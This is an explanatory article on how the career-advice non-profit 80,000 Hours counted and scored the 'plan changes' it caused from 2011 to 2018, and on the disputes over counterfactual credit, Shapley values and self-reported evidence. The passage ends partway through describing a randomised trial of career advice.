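# How 80,000 Hours measures the effect of its career advice, and the dispute over its figures

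## What 80,000 Hours does and how it first counted changed careers, 2011–2015

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill founded it in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford. They had presented their early ideas in a lecture, and several people in the audience decided to change their career plans. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into moving people into work on the risks of advanced AI. It now has more than 50 staff, and reports that over 3,000 people have told it they moved to higher-impact careers because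 of its advice. Since its first full evaluation in 2014, such counts have been its main evidence that it works, and its staff have changed how they produce them several times.

Most users find the organisation through its website, which had 6.6 million visits in 2024, or through its podcast of long interviews. It also runs a job board, which listed about 5,500 vacancies that year, and a one-to-one advising service, which held 1,317 calls. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that all of this cost $10.38 million in 2024. A smaller team draws up lists of candidates for employers' hiring managers. De Santis, in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reported in August 2026 that the team's database held more than 16,000 people and that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in its latest quarter.

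Users pay nothing, so donors cover the cost. By January 2026 they had given about £45 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A member of the foundation's capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team's job is to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, now mostly those from AI.

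Nobody can observe whether that money achieves its purpose. If no AI catastrophe happens, the people whom 80,000 Hours advised might have helped prevent one or might have made no difference, and many of them will work for decades before anyone could guess which. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs evidence within a year or two. When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained a grant of $1,125,000, it cited the number of career changes that 80,000 Hours had reported as evidence of a good track record, and it forecast how many more the organisation would report that year. Open Philanthropy listed plan changes, along with newsletter subscriptions and workshop attendance, as "proxies for outcomes we care about".

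The proxy stands in for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. Suppose a student talks to an adviser and at 24 goes into AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. Without the call, she would have heard about the field from friends and joined it at 27. 80,000 Hours has then added three years of research, less the value of whatever she would otherwise have done in those years. She could truthfully answer a survey with "yes, you changed my career" whether the call had added three years of research or a forty-year career.

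### The 20% rule and the first 107 cases

At first 80,000 Hours counted members, and it had about 1,000 when it closed its membership scheme. In May 2013 Nick Beckstead, a trustee who later led Open Philanthropy's investigation for the 2017 grant, estimated that one more member was worth $11,000 in lifetime donations to effective charities. He gave a range of $700 to $170,000 and warned against relying heavily on the estimate. Membership was also an imprecise measure of career changes. When staff surveyed the members, only 37% of those who replied expected to make a significant or complete career change because of 80,000 Hours.

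The replacement was the "significant plan change". 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, published in May 2014, says a person had made one if they reported that the probability they gave to pursuing some mission, cause or next step had moved by 20% or more, they attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible story about how their contact with the organisation had caused it. The standard example was someone who expects to go to medical school with probability 55% and law school with probability 45%, reads an article on the blog, and moves to 75% and 25%, which was the smallest shift that could count. Staff rarely had probabilities, so when someone told them that their best guess had changed, staff treated this as a shift of more than 20%.

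Most of the early cases came from an open survey in January and February 2014, which drew 206 responses. 80,000 Hours asked whether it had caused people to significantly change their career plans, and added "Please be brutally honest." Sixty-six people answered yes and 139 no. Respondents described their plans before and after, usually in one to three sentences, and staff used these descriptions to decide who met the definition. 80,000 Hours (2014) admitted that this was a judgement call and liable to bias. Staff also asked whether people had acted on their new plans. Of 63 plan changers, 28 had taken significant steps, such as starting a new job or raising their donations, 8 had taken small steps, and 2 had run into difficulties. The other 25 left the question blank or said it was too soon.

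The May 2014 analysis put the total at 107 plan changes by December 2013. Of these, 58 came from the survey, 20 from an evaluation of coaching (then the name for one-to-one advice), 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 from the staff's own knowledge. Staff dated 14 of the changes to 2011, 34 to 2012 and 59 to 2013, with a fair amount of guesswork. They had no basis for estimating the year in 15% of cases, so they spread those in proportion to the rest.

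Staff drew a random sample of 20 people to see what the changes were. Twelve had become more likely to pursue earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Six had become more likely to work at an effective altruist organisation, and three to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster on that scale. Work on AI risk, now the organisation's dominant cause, would have fallen under existential risk, so it was a minor part of the early results.

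80,000 Hours compared its costs with the 107 plan changes. It had spent £147,000 in cash and about 13 years of labour. Staff valued the labour at £233,000, their estimate of what the team could have donated if its members had earned to give instead. Together these come to £380,000, though the analysis gives the total as £370,000 in one place and £350,000 in another. Dividing any of these totals by 107 gives roughly the headline figure of £3,500 per plan change.

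Staff estimated the benefits in three ways, of which the donation estimate is the easiest to check. Thirty-nine of the 107 were earning to give. They expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years and credited 80,000 Hours with about £700,000 of it, roughly double the costs. The five largest donors accounted for £565,000 of that, about four-fifths, and staff extrapolated the rest from a small random sample. Staff thought the costs would exceed the benefit only if adjusting for bias, delay and the value of the careers these donors had passed up cut the estimate by more than half, which they called "plausible but somewhat pessimistic".

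80,000 Hours compared the years of work it had redirected with the years it had used. It assumed that people change jobs about every four years, so a 20% shift over that time is 0.8 years of work spent differently, or 86 years across 107 people. The organisation had used 13 years of labour, plus cash worth about five more years at a graduate's salary, for a total of 18. It had therefore redirected about five times as much labour as it had used, and would break even if the new careers did 20% more good than the old ones. The 0.8 figure is weak because the 20% was a threshold in a definition, and staff had not measured each person's shift. They conceded that the figure might be too high because it lacked a proper counterfactual adjustment.

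Staff also wrote up the 13 most promising cases since July 2012, when the organisation went full-time. These included the founder of Animal Charity Evaluators and an Oxford graduate entering politics who would otherwise have become a lawyer or an academic. Staff thought these cases alone might well cover the costs.

Staff were over 80% confident that the plan changes had justified the money and time, and guessed they were worth between one and ten times as much. They also wrote that they had probably overstated their influence rather than understated it, because the people reporting changes were supporters and about a quarter knew the team personally. They hoped to hand more of the evaluation to outsiders and perhaps run a randomised trial of coaching. 80,000 Hours' *Summary of the annual review May 2014* (2014) treated the 107 as "initial proof of concept" and as a reason to turn to the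 quality of the programmes.

### From 107 to 188

The next impact survey opened in November 2014 and closed in early March 2015, with a $200 prize for one respondent drawn at random. It brought in 218 responses (217 in the table of results), and 85 people answered yes to the question about a significant change of plans. Staff removed 13 whom they had already counted the year before. They removed another 18 who had given only a vague answer or an intention to change later, and so accepted 54. Smaller sources made up the rest of the new total in 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015):

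| Source | Plan changes |
|---|---|
| Total in the 2014 evaluation | 107 |
| Impact survey, November 2014 to March 2015 | 54 |
| Website survey, 2014 | 8 |
| Website survey, 2015 | 9 |
| Coaching feedback, 2014 and 2015 | 9 |
| Staff's own knowledge | 1 |
| Total | 188 |

This total is for the end of April 2015, although the post's opening sentence gives the year as 2014. The survey had not opened in April 2014, the post's table gives April 2015, and 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) gives 188 for the year ending April 2015, up from 107 a year earlier. The post's table also lists nine changes from the 2015 website survey, which is the number needed to reach the total, but its text gives six.

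Of the 54 people from the impact survey, 39 named reading the website as the main trigger, 12 named a conversation with someone in the community, and 2 named coaching. This mattered because 80,000 Hours wanted to grow, and a website, unlike coaching, can reach another thousand people at almost no cost.

The May 2015 review also showed the cash cost per plan change falling from £3,978 at the end of 2013 to £1,667 in April 2015. Much of that fall arises because the review counted each change in the year staff recorded it, which left only 37 for 2013. The previous year's analysis had counted all 107 changes in the period up to December 2013, which gives a cost of about £1,370 per change (£147,000 divided by 107).

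### The 2015 definition

As part of the same review, 80,000 Hours dropped the 20% rule. *New definition of a significant plan change* explains that a 20% shift in confidence is hard to measure and fits badly with what people ordinarily mean by a change of plan. Read literally, the rule also covered someone who went from 80% to 100% confidence in their existing plan, although staff had never counted such cases.

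Under the new definition, a change counted if a person told 80,000 Hours that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The person had to name the old path, the new path and the kind of contact with 80,000 Hours that had made the difference. Moving from academia to politics counted, as did moving from mathematics to economics within academia. Growing more confident in an existing choice did not count, nor did doing an internship in another field before returning to the original plan. Edits in the autumn of 2015 broadened the definition to include changes of degree course. They also lowered the threshold for people who kept their career but gave more, from an extra 20% of income to an extra 10%.

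The old rule required staff to give a plausible causal story. Under the new one, they accepted the person's own word on what had caused the change and whether it was an improvement. How far to trust such reports became the subject of a long argument. 80,000 Hours knew that this was not the same as measuring counterfactual impact, so it treated its total impact as the number of plan changes multiplied by their average value. Staff could update the count every month with little room for dispute. They would estimate the average value only once every year or two, taking into account whether the new careers were really better and whether other groups would have caused the changes anyway.

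Dividing the work this way is sensible as long as somebody does the second half, but in 2015 nobody did. The May review did not include a new detailed evaluation, on the grounds that the cost per plan change had fallen and the value of each seemed to have risen.

80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*, published in July 2016, put the total at 453 by the end of 2015, with 353 of them recorded that year. Visitors to the website more than tripled in 2015, to about 514,000. Staff had also revised the counts for earlier years down slightly, because some people had since made a further and more valuable change, which moved them into a later year, and new information had ruled out some old cases.

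A total like this is flawed because it counts a graduate who pledges a tenth of her income to charity the same as a scientist who takes a senior post researching one of the world's most pressing problems. In the May 2015 review, the ten largest donors expected to give an extra £6.9 million over three years because of 80,000 Hours. Spread over all 188 plan changes, that came to £37,000 each, up from £6,500 the year before. The rise came from one new large donor and one existing donor who had raised their estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Summary of our annual review May 2015* (2015) set a target of fifty plan changes a month by October 2016, up from about ten, which could have been met entirely with small changes. In October 2015 staff began to score each change by its estimated value. The number of new changes had grown by 377% that year, while the count weighted by score had grown by 120%.

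## Scoring changed careers in points, 2015–2018

In October 2015, staff began scoring plan changes to estimate how much counterfactual impact would follow from each. The possible scores were initially 0.1, 1 and 10. 80,000 Hours gave a 10 to someone who, largely because of its advice, joined an organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell or became a donor of more than $100,000 a year. Someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10% of lifetime income to effective charities, got a 1. Someone who was building general skills, with no clear link to a pressing problem, got 0.1. The sum of the scores is the number of "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC points.

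80,000 Hours (2016) explained that the scores should make it harder to grow by adding many small changes, but it still grew that way in 2016. Staff recorded over 200 plan changes in October, four times their old monthly target, and by November they had tripled the monthly rate of points. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* attributes most of the growth to changes that scored 1, which came from workshops, online tools and surveys, and pledges. By the end of November the all-time total was 1,854 changes worth 1,505 points. Only 32 changes from 2015 and 2016 had scored 10. Half of the people who made them had gone to work at effective altruist organisations, and two had gone into AI safety research.

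80,000 Hours also cited the points when seeking funding, telling donors in 2016 that it was recording about 130 a month. It conceded to them that its evidence was less robust than that of some other organisations. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy spot-checked documents on individual changes. He was fairly confident that at least half of the points represented something meaningful and valuable, although the foundation found some of the documents "salesy". He would have given somewhat more weight to changes scored 10 and somewhat less to those scored 0.1.

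During 2017, staff decided that some of the career changes they had scored 10 were worth at least a hundred times as much as others, and at the end of the year they split them into scores of 10, 100 and 1000. In 2018 they stopped tracking changes scored 0.1.

### How staff scored a change

The fullest account of the procedure is in the notes that 80,000 Hours published with its December 2018 review. The process began when someone reported a shift that met the 2015 definition of a plan change, usually in an online survey or after a one-to-one call. Staff then chose a bucket based on how likely they thought the shift was to have happened otherwise and how much they thought it had raised the person's impact.

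The website surveys brought in thousands of responses. From 2018, staff skimmed each one for possible 10s and looked closely at a random sample of the rest to estimate the number of 1s. For the most valuable cases, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked outsiders to value the change. If someone had moved into AI safety research, for example, they would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess that person's potential.

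The table shows typical changes, the average value staff put on each bucket in 2017 (in "donor dollars", explained below), and the weights they thought more accurate by the end of 2018.

| Rating | Typical change | Average value, 2017 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or switching degree subject to build skills | $7,000 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or taking a junior job at an effective altruist non-profit | $100,000 | 10 |
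| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $1.6 million | 150 |
| 1000 | Similar to a rated-100 change, with roughly ten times the impact | $20 million | 2,000 |

Two rated-10 changes and one rated-1 change make 21 points. Staff should have been equally happy with ten rated-10 changes or one rated-100 change, but they thought changes in the top buckets were worth more than their labels, so 80,000 Hours revised the weights. The new weights are almost exactly the 2017 dollar values divided by $10,000, so any doubt about the dollar values applies to the reweighted points too.

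Staff could revise a rating for years after first giving it. If they rated a career change 1 in 2014 and raised it to 10 in 2015, they added one point to the 2014 total and nine to the 2015 total. They lowered the rating if the person did not follow through. They also rated unproven changes below what they thought the changes were worth, and usually wanted evidence of follow-through before giving 100, so the average rating tended to rise over time.

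Staff thought that a person with a rated-10 change often had slightly better than a one-in-ten chance of going on to a rated-100 role. The move towards AI made such speculative changes more common, because a future researcher may need years of graduate school. In 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff estimated that 40% of people with rated-10 changes that year had started to have an impact, down from 72% the year before. More than 15 people in graduate school were aiming for technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and one of them had published a paper on the subject.

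### From corporate law to AI policy

In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours chose Cullen, a law student at Harvard, as one example of a rated-100 change. Cullen was already interested in effective altruism and planned either to practise corporate law and donate much of the salary or to work in environmental or prison law. In 2017 Cullen applied for one-to-one advice. The adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested that AI policy could be a good fit and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. These introductions led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, at the time part of the Future of Humanity Institute. By the time of the review Cullen was working there part-time and intended to join OpenAI as a policy researcher after graduating.

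Staff and Cullen both thought it quite unlikely that Cullen would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours. The order of events supports this, since Cullen planned to go into law until the adviser suggested something else, and the adviser's introductions led to the job. But other people had drawn Cullen into effective altruism, experts in the field typically gave further guidance in such cases, and the Center made the job offer. Staff acknowledged that 80,000 Hours was only partly responsible for the gain in such cases, even when the change could not have happened without it. Someone already close to the movement might also have heard about AI policy from someone else a year or two later.

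Other cases were less clear-cut. Michael Page, a former lawyer who became an AI policy adviser at OpenAI, estimated that he entered AI policy work two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours. Caleb, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he applied for advice. He went on to a security studies degree at Georgetown University, and estimated that there was a less than 50% chance he would have been on that path anyway. Otherwise, he would most likely have pursued a less prestigious degree at home with the same goal.

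Staff discounted each change for the chance that 80,000 Hours had not caused it, and for the chance that the person would later have moved into an equally valuable role anyway. The discount ranged from 20% or less to 80% or more. A change worth $1 million before discounting would be worth $200,000 after an 80% discount, twice the average rated-10 change, or $800,000 after a 20% discount, half the average rated-100 change. Two careful people who disagreed about what Cullen would have done without 80,000 Hours could easily have chosen different ratings.

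### The yearly totals

The notes to the 2018 review give figures for every year recalculated on the new scale. The counts below leave out a few downgraded and negative changes, and the points for each year include changes to earlier ratings.

| Year | Rated-1 | Rated-10 | Rated-100 | Rated-1000 | Points | Reweighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 89 |
| 2014 | 57 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 266 | 299 |
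| 2015 | 144 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 614 | 771 |
| 2016 | 653 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 1,084 | 888 |
| 2017 | 632 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2,211 | 3,072 |
| 2018 | 487 | 38 | 10 | 0 | 1,713 | 2,068 |
| Total | 1,986 | 133 | 20 | 1 | 5,981 | 7,187 |

The choice of weights greatly affects how fast the total grows. In 2016, when most of the new changes scored 1, the total grew by 77% with the plain weights and by 15% with the revised ones.

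One person's case accounts for much of the 2017 total. Staff first recorded it in 2016, when they would have valued it at about $3 million. In 2017 they raised the value to $20 million and the rating to 1000. If the earlier value corresponded to a rating of 100, the upgrade added 900 points, about two-fifths of the year's total. On the revised weights it added 1,850 points, or 60%. Staff were far from sure of the new value, giving a 10% chance that it was below $700,000 and a 10% chance that it was above $60 million.

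That upgrade came in the same year as the new scale, which makes the growth in 2017 hard to interpret. The total rose by 31%, to 1,205 points, on the old scale and doubled on the new one. In December 2016 Open Philanthropy had estimated a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would report at least 1,500 points for 2017, and a 33% chance that it would report at least 2,400. The total on the old scale was below both thresholds. On the new scale 80,000 Hours first reported roughly 2,400 points, which later revisions reduced to 2,211.

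### Why the total fell in 2018

In 2018 the total fell by 23%, to 1,713 points, and staff missed their target of 2,200. The simplest reason is that they recorded no new rated-1000 change. They had estimated only a 25–50% chance of recording one. Excluding the 900 points from the 2017 case, the total rose by 31%.

The number of rated-1 changes fell by 145. Staff thought this was mainly because they had put less effort into finding them. They had removed several prominent requests to fill in a survey, and the number of people who completed one fell from 6,680 in 2017 to 3,909 in 2018. Rated-10 changes fell from 50 to 38. Staff suspected that they had become stricter and had undercounted these changes by about 20%, which would explain most of the drop, but they could not rule out that one-to-one advice had become less effective.

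80,000 Hours had also lost advising time because one team member was unexpectedly away for more than six months. It estimated that this absence reduced its total by 100 to 300 points. It advised 217 people that year, while 3,800 joined the waiting list.

Meanwhile the number of new rated-100 changes, the kind staff most wanted, rose from two to ten. Most of the credit belonged to work in earlier years, because people took 1.2 years on average, and sometimes more than three, to reach that rating after receiving advice. Staff had predicted that work already done would bring in about 1,100 points in 2018, half of the target, even if they cut the organisation back to one person who kept the website running and recorded the points.

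The same delay distorts comparisons between groups advised at different times. Staff credited advising in 2014–2016 with about 1 point per hour, advising in the second half of 2017 with 0.7, and advising in 2018 with 0.3, but the recent groups had had little time to earn high ratings. Staff estimated the earliest group's points from its four known changes rated 100, which they assumed made up 70% of the total.

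An annual total is therefore a poor guide to how well 80,000 Hours did that year. It depends on how hard staff searched for changes, how strictly they scored them, and what work they had done years earlier. A single unusual case can affect the total more than all of these factors combined.

In 2018 staff also began to record negative changes, where they thought they had reduced someone's impact or even made it harmful. They found five, four rated −1 and one rated −10, and gave no details in case readers could identify the people. These took 14 points off a total of almost 6,000. Staff thought they had probably missed others, and added a question about harm to their survey. The survey is unlikely to reach the people most relevant to that question, since someone whom the website put off a field altogether has little reason to fill it in.

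### What a point cost and what it was worth

In its July 2016 update, 80,000 Hours put its spending up to the end of 2015 at £821 a point. At the end of 2016, *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* also estimated what the points were worth. By then, 80,000 Hours had spent about £700,000 and recorded about 1,500 points on the old scale, or £470 a point. Staff, freelancers, interns and volunteers had also put in a total of 28 years of work. If they had earned to give instead, they might have donated £18,000 for each of those years, or £504,000 in all. Staff used £1.5 million as a rough figure for the total cost, or £1,000 a point.

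80,000 Hours had tracked 115 people who took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016 because of its influence. These pledges made up 13% of the year's points. Giving What We Can valued each pledge at £58,000 in extra donations, so the pledges alone were worth about £7,500 for each of the year's points. The estimate for large donors depended more on future donations. Fifteen of them credited 80,000 Hours with £676,000 they had already given, less than half of the £1.5 million, and another £6.1 million they expected to give by 2019.

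For AI safety, staff could cite only potential results. They had advised about 50 people with relevant expertise one-to-one, one of whom had taken a job at a leading AI organisation. People working on AI risk had told them that one more safety researcher was worth $1 million a year in donations, so they reasoned that a single success would cover everything they had spent.

In 2017 staff converted all of this into donor dollars. The value of a plan change in this unit is the extra sum that would have done as much good if given to the charities 80,000 Hours' donors would otherwise have supported. It should allow for the chance that the person would have changed anyway or will drop out, for the value of their old path, and for delay. Staff estimated that all their plan changes together were worth $55.8 million, 29 times what they had spent. When they added the value of what staff could have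 done elsewhere to the spending, the ratio fell to 9.6.

By the December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million, used 27 years of full-time staff labour, and recorded about 6,000 points. Staff again estimated what each point took, reporting $45,000 and 0.45 years of labour per 100 points, but they seem to have calculated the two figures on different scales. The $45,000 fits the reweighted total, since $3.25 million divided by 7,187 points gives $45,200 per 100, while the original total gives about $53,000. The 0.45 years fits only the original total, and the reweighted one would give 0.38.

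They then treated 100 points as one rated-100 change, although the revised weights give such a change 150 points. At 150 points, each change took about $68,000 and 0.57 years of labour. Staff believed that the median rated-100 change added at least a year of work about as effective as their own, after allowing for what would have happened anyway, and concluded that the benefits were more than double the costs. With the corrected figure, the benefits are about 1.8 times the costs. Including freelancers, interns, volunteers and shared staff raises the total labour to 45.8 years, or 0.96 years per change, and almost eliminates the margin. An hour of a volunteer's time would probably have been less valuable elsewhere than an hour of a full-time staff member's, so the true figure should lie between 0.57 and 0.96 years.

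The dollar comparison looks far more favourable. Staff consulted donors and researchers, who typically said that moving someone into a role rated 100 several years sooner was worth $1 million to $3 million in donations to a fund for improving the long-term future. That is 15 to 44 times the $68,000.

Staff distrusted these values. An extra dollar is worth less as a field gets more money, so the unit changes from year to year, and people in effective altruism disagreed enormously about how much extra funding would achieve. The method was also unstable. Staff valued a year of their own staff's time at $25,000 for the years up to 2015, $86,000 for 2016 and $528,000 for 2017, as they switched from estimating what people might have donated to using surveys of what effective altruist organisations would pay to keep their recruits. In 2018 they stopped publishing such estimates, having decided that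 they should have been more sceptical of the survey, partly because they had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits might take up.

When 80,000 Hours announced the 2017 review on an online forum, a reader objected that central effective altruist organisations choose among several good candidates. This meant that if 80,000 Hours sent them the person they hired, it added only the difference between that person and the next best. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were so short of talent that an extra person was valuable even after allowing for this, and cited the same survey as evidence.

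Staff also thought they might be overvaluing junior roles, since many people told them that the fields they cared about had a greater shortage of senior staff. In early 2018, leading people in AI safety told them that an aspiring researcher in the field should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Staff revised their advice to say the top ten but remained unsure, and some of the people they had advised in 2017 were still following the old recommendations. Staff noted that a machine learning degree would also prepare these people for AI policy and engineering. In the 2018 review, they acknowledged significant reasons to think the $1 million to $3 million estimates were too high and encouraged prospective donors to make their own assessments.

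## Would it have happened anyway, and which organisation gets the credit?

80,000 Hours discounted each plan change for the chance that the person would have made it anyway, but other organisations could still count the same change. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes the career of Catherine, who found 80,000 Hours by searching online before university. She then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, argued about AI safety with friends there, did two research fellowships and applied for a job at Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours, the student group and both fellowships could each claim some credit. In a 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, had also influenced their career plans.

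### Claims that add up to more than the whole

In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) compared this problem with one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate groups there estimated the deaths from each disease, and in one poor country their figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than 100% of all deaths. Joey, who worked at the non-profit Charity Science, feared that the impact claimed by effective altruist organisations also added up to more than their actual total.

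Joey's example is a donor who hears about effective altruism from Charity Science, signs the pledges of two other organisations and gives $1,000 to GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 on this donor, each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The same can happen with careers. The founders of a new charity, Fortify Health, believed they would not have started it without Charity Science's support, so they and Charity Science could each claim all of its impact.

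Joey wanted organisations to publish their methods and make them more consistent, but thought the real solution was independent evaluation. That would probably take months or years of full-time work for each organisation, and the results would depend heavily on which causes the evaluators valued.

One person who replied to Joey argued that counterfactual claims do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose Giving What We Can has only one member, Darren, who gives $1 million to charity because of it. Charities would have received $1 million less without Darren, or without Giving What We Can. Both can correctly claim $1 million because each claim compares what happened with a different alternative, but it is a mistake to add the claims together.

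Donors can easily make that mistake. Another commenter imagined GiveWell spending $6 on research and a second group spending $6 on publicising it, which together raise $10. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor who pays only for the publicity raises $10 for $6, while a donor who pays for both spends $12 to raise the same $10. Coefficient Giving is much like the donor who pays for both, since it funds university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several AI safety training programmes as well as 80,000 Hours. It therefore has good reason to compare their combined cost with their combined effect.

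A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change. Staff usually assumed that they had brought the change forward by six months to four years, and sometimes deducted other groups' costs. This would make it hard for different organisations' combined claims to exceed 100% of the impact, but 30% was not a limit, and 80,000 Hours claimed at least 80% of the value of some plan changes. A few highly rated changes make up most of the total, so the share it claimed for those matters most.

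Organisations can also claim too little. Suppose a local group raises a student's chance of going into AI safety from 10% to 60%, and an adviser later persuades her. If someone asks whether she would have gone into the field without the adviser, she may say "probably", so the adviser gets no credit, and she may not think of the local group at all.

### Dividing the credit for Sally

In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours used a made-up example to explain why it was unhappy with counterfactual impact as a measure. Sally makes a plan change worth 50 units after Group A has spent 49 hours helping her and Group B has spent one. If she needed help from both groups, each claims all 50 units because the change would not have happened without it, and together they claim 100. If help from either group would have been enough, each claims 0, since removing one of them makes no difference.

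Something similar may have happened with Habiba Islam, whose case is in the same notes. In 2018, 80,000 Hours and Will MacAskill independently encouraged her to apply for an administrative job at two Oxford research institutes, and she took it. If encouragement from either one would have been enough, neither had any counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours staff had another reason to claim credit, because she had attended the organisation's first presentation in 2011 and they thought she would probably not have got involved in effective altruism otherwise. After that presentation she took a Giving What We Can pledge to give away everything she earned above £25,000, so Giving What We Can could also claim part of her impact.

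The Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. The groups join one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds at that point. Its Shapley value is the average of these additions over every possible order of joining. For n groups, where v is the value that a set of groups can achieve and P is the set that joined before group i, the formula is:

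Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

With two groups there are only two orders:

| Case | Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally needs both | A, then B | 0 | 50 |
| Sally needs both | B, then A | 50 | 0 |
| Sally needs both | Average | 25 | 25 |
| Either is enough | A, then B | 50 | 0 |
| Either is enough | B, then A | 0 | 50 |
| Either is enough | Average | 25 | 25 |

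Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project gives each of them a counterfactual impact of 15, so they both prefer it, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

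The shares depend on whom the calculation includes. Sally was also necessary. If she counts as a third participant and needed both groups, each of the three gets 16.7 units. If either group would have been enough, Sally gets 33.3 units and the groups get 8.3 each. The equal shares in the table also don't resolve 80,000 Hours' original complaint, because Group B gets as much credit for one hour as Group A gets for 49. Treating each hour as a separate participant would give A 49 units and B one, provided Sally needed every hour, but there is no obvious rule for choosing between hours and organisations.

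Sempere found the same problem in an example about an imaginary non-profit that reminds people in India to get vaccinated. Splitting the government into ten agencies raised the non-profit's cost per vaccination from $0.40 to $2.20. That was still much cheaper than the agencies' cost of about $17 per vaccination, and Sempere suspected that something similar was true of 80,000 Hours.

Even a fair division of credit may not show a funder what an extra dollar would achieve. Groups A and B get 25 units each whether Sally needed both of them or only one. If she needed both, a funder who stops supporting B loses the whole plan change, but if either was enough, the funder saves the money without losing the plan change.

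The same difficulty arises for Alice if Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project. She can now add 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding her own project, so she should join him, although her Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5. A defender of the method would say that Bob's gift is now fixed and only Alice still has a decision to make. With one participant, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. The method is therefore most useful when several funders are still deciding and can coordinate. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation.

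The Shapley value also requires more guesses about what would otherwise have happened. To divide the credit for Sally, an evaluator has to estimate what she would have done with help from A alone, from B alone and from neither. With ten organisations, there are 1,024 such combinations. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had considered other ways of sharing credit and found major drawbacks in each, so it continued to estimate its counterfactual impact.

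80,000 Hours also had trouble dividing credit among its own programmes. In the 2018 notes, staff credited advising with every plan change that advisers had discovered or partly caused, even if the website had also played a part. They said that isolating the effect of advising would mean dividing the figures by roughly two or three. That would reduce the 1 point per hour they reported for 2014–2016 to 0.3–0.5.

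Staff also asked people what had mattered most to their plan changes. For rated-10 changes in 2018, 21 of 39 answers were the online research and 12 were advising. For rated-100 changes in 2017 and 2018, only 2 of 13 were the research, while 5 were advising and 4 were a conversation with someone in the community. Almost all of the most valuable changes had involved some personal contact, either with staff or with other people in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours was therefore most likely to share credit with others for the changes worth the most points.

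### What people can say about their own careers

Most of this evidence comes from people's own accounts, and the people who give them are probably not typical. In 2018 the number of people who filled in an impact survey equalled 0.24% of the website's traffic. The total count of plan changes is therefore probably too low, since staff never hear from many of the people they influenced. But people who like 80,000 Hours are more likely to answer, and they may also credit it with more influence than others would.

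Someone who became an AI safety researcher after a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser can only guess whether she would have entered the field without it. When Open Philanthropy surveyed people about their careers in 2020, it warned that respondents may remember their past beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. A researcher who makes this mistake will think she was always going to work on AI safety, and will give 80,000 Hours too little credit.

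Gratitude biases answers in the other direction. When an adviser has spent time on someone's plans and introduced them to possible employers, it would be awkward to reply that none of this made any difference. Open Philanthropy suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

### A randomised test of career advice

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork, because the control group shows what happens without the advice. In 2014, 80,000 Hours hoped to run one on its coaching. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal advocacy, later ran two. One tested one-to-one calls of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. The organisation invited a random half of the applicants to take part, and apologised to the rest that it could not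 offer them the service.

Animal Advocacy Careers invited 68 of the 134 people who applied for calls, and 62 had one. It invited 161 of the 321 who applied for the course, of whom 120 completed at least a tenth of it and 42 completed all of it. Six months after people applied, it asked those it had invited and those it had turned away about their attitudes and any changes to their careers or plans. It compared everyone in the two groups, including invited people who had not used the service, so that dropouts from the course would not leave only the keenest people in the comparison.

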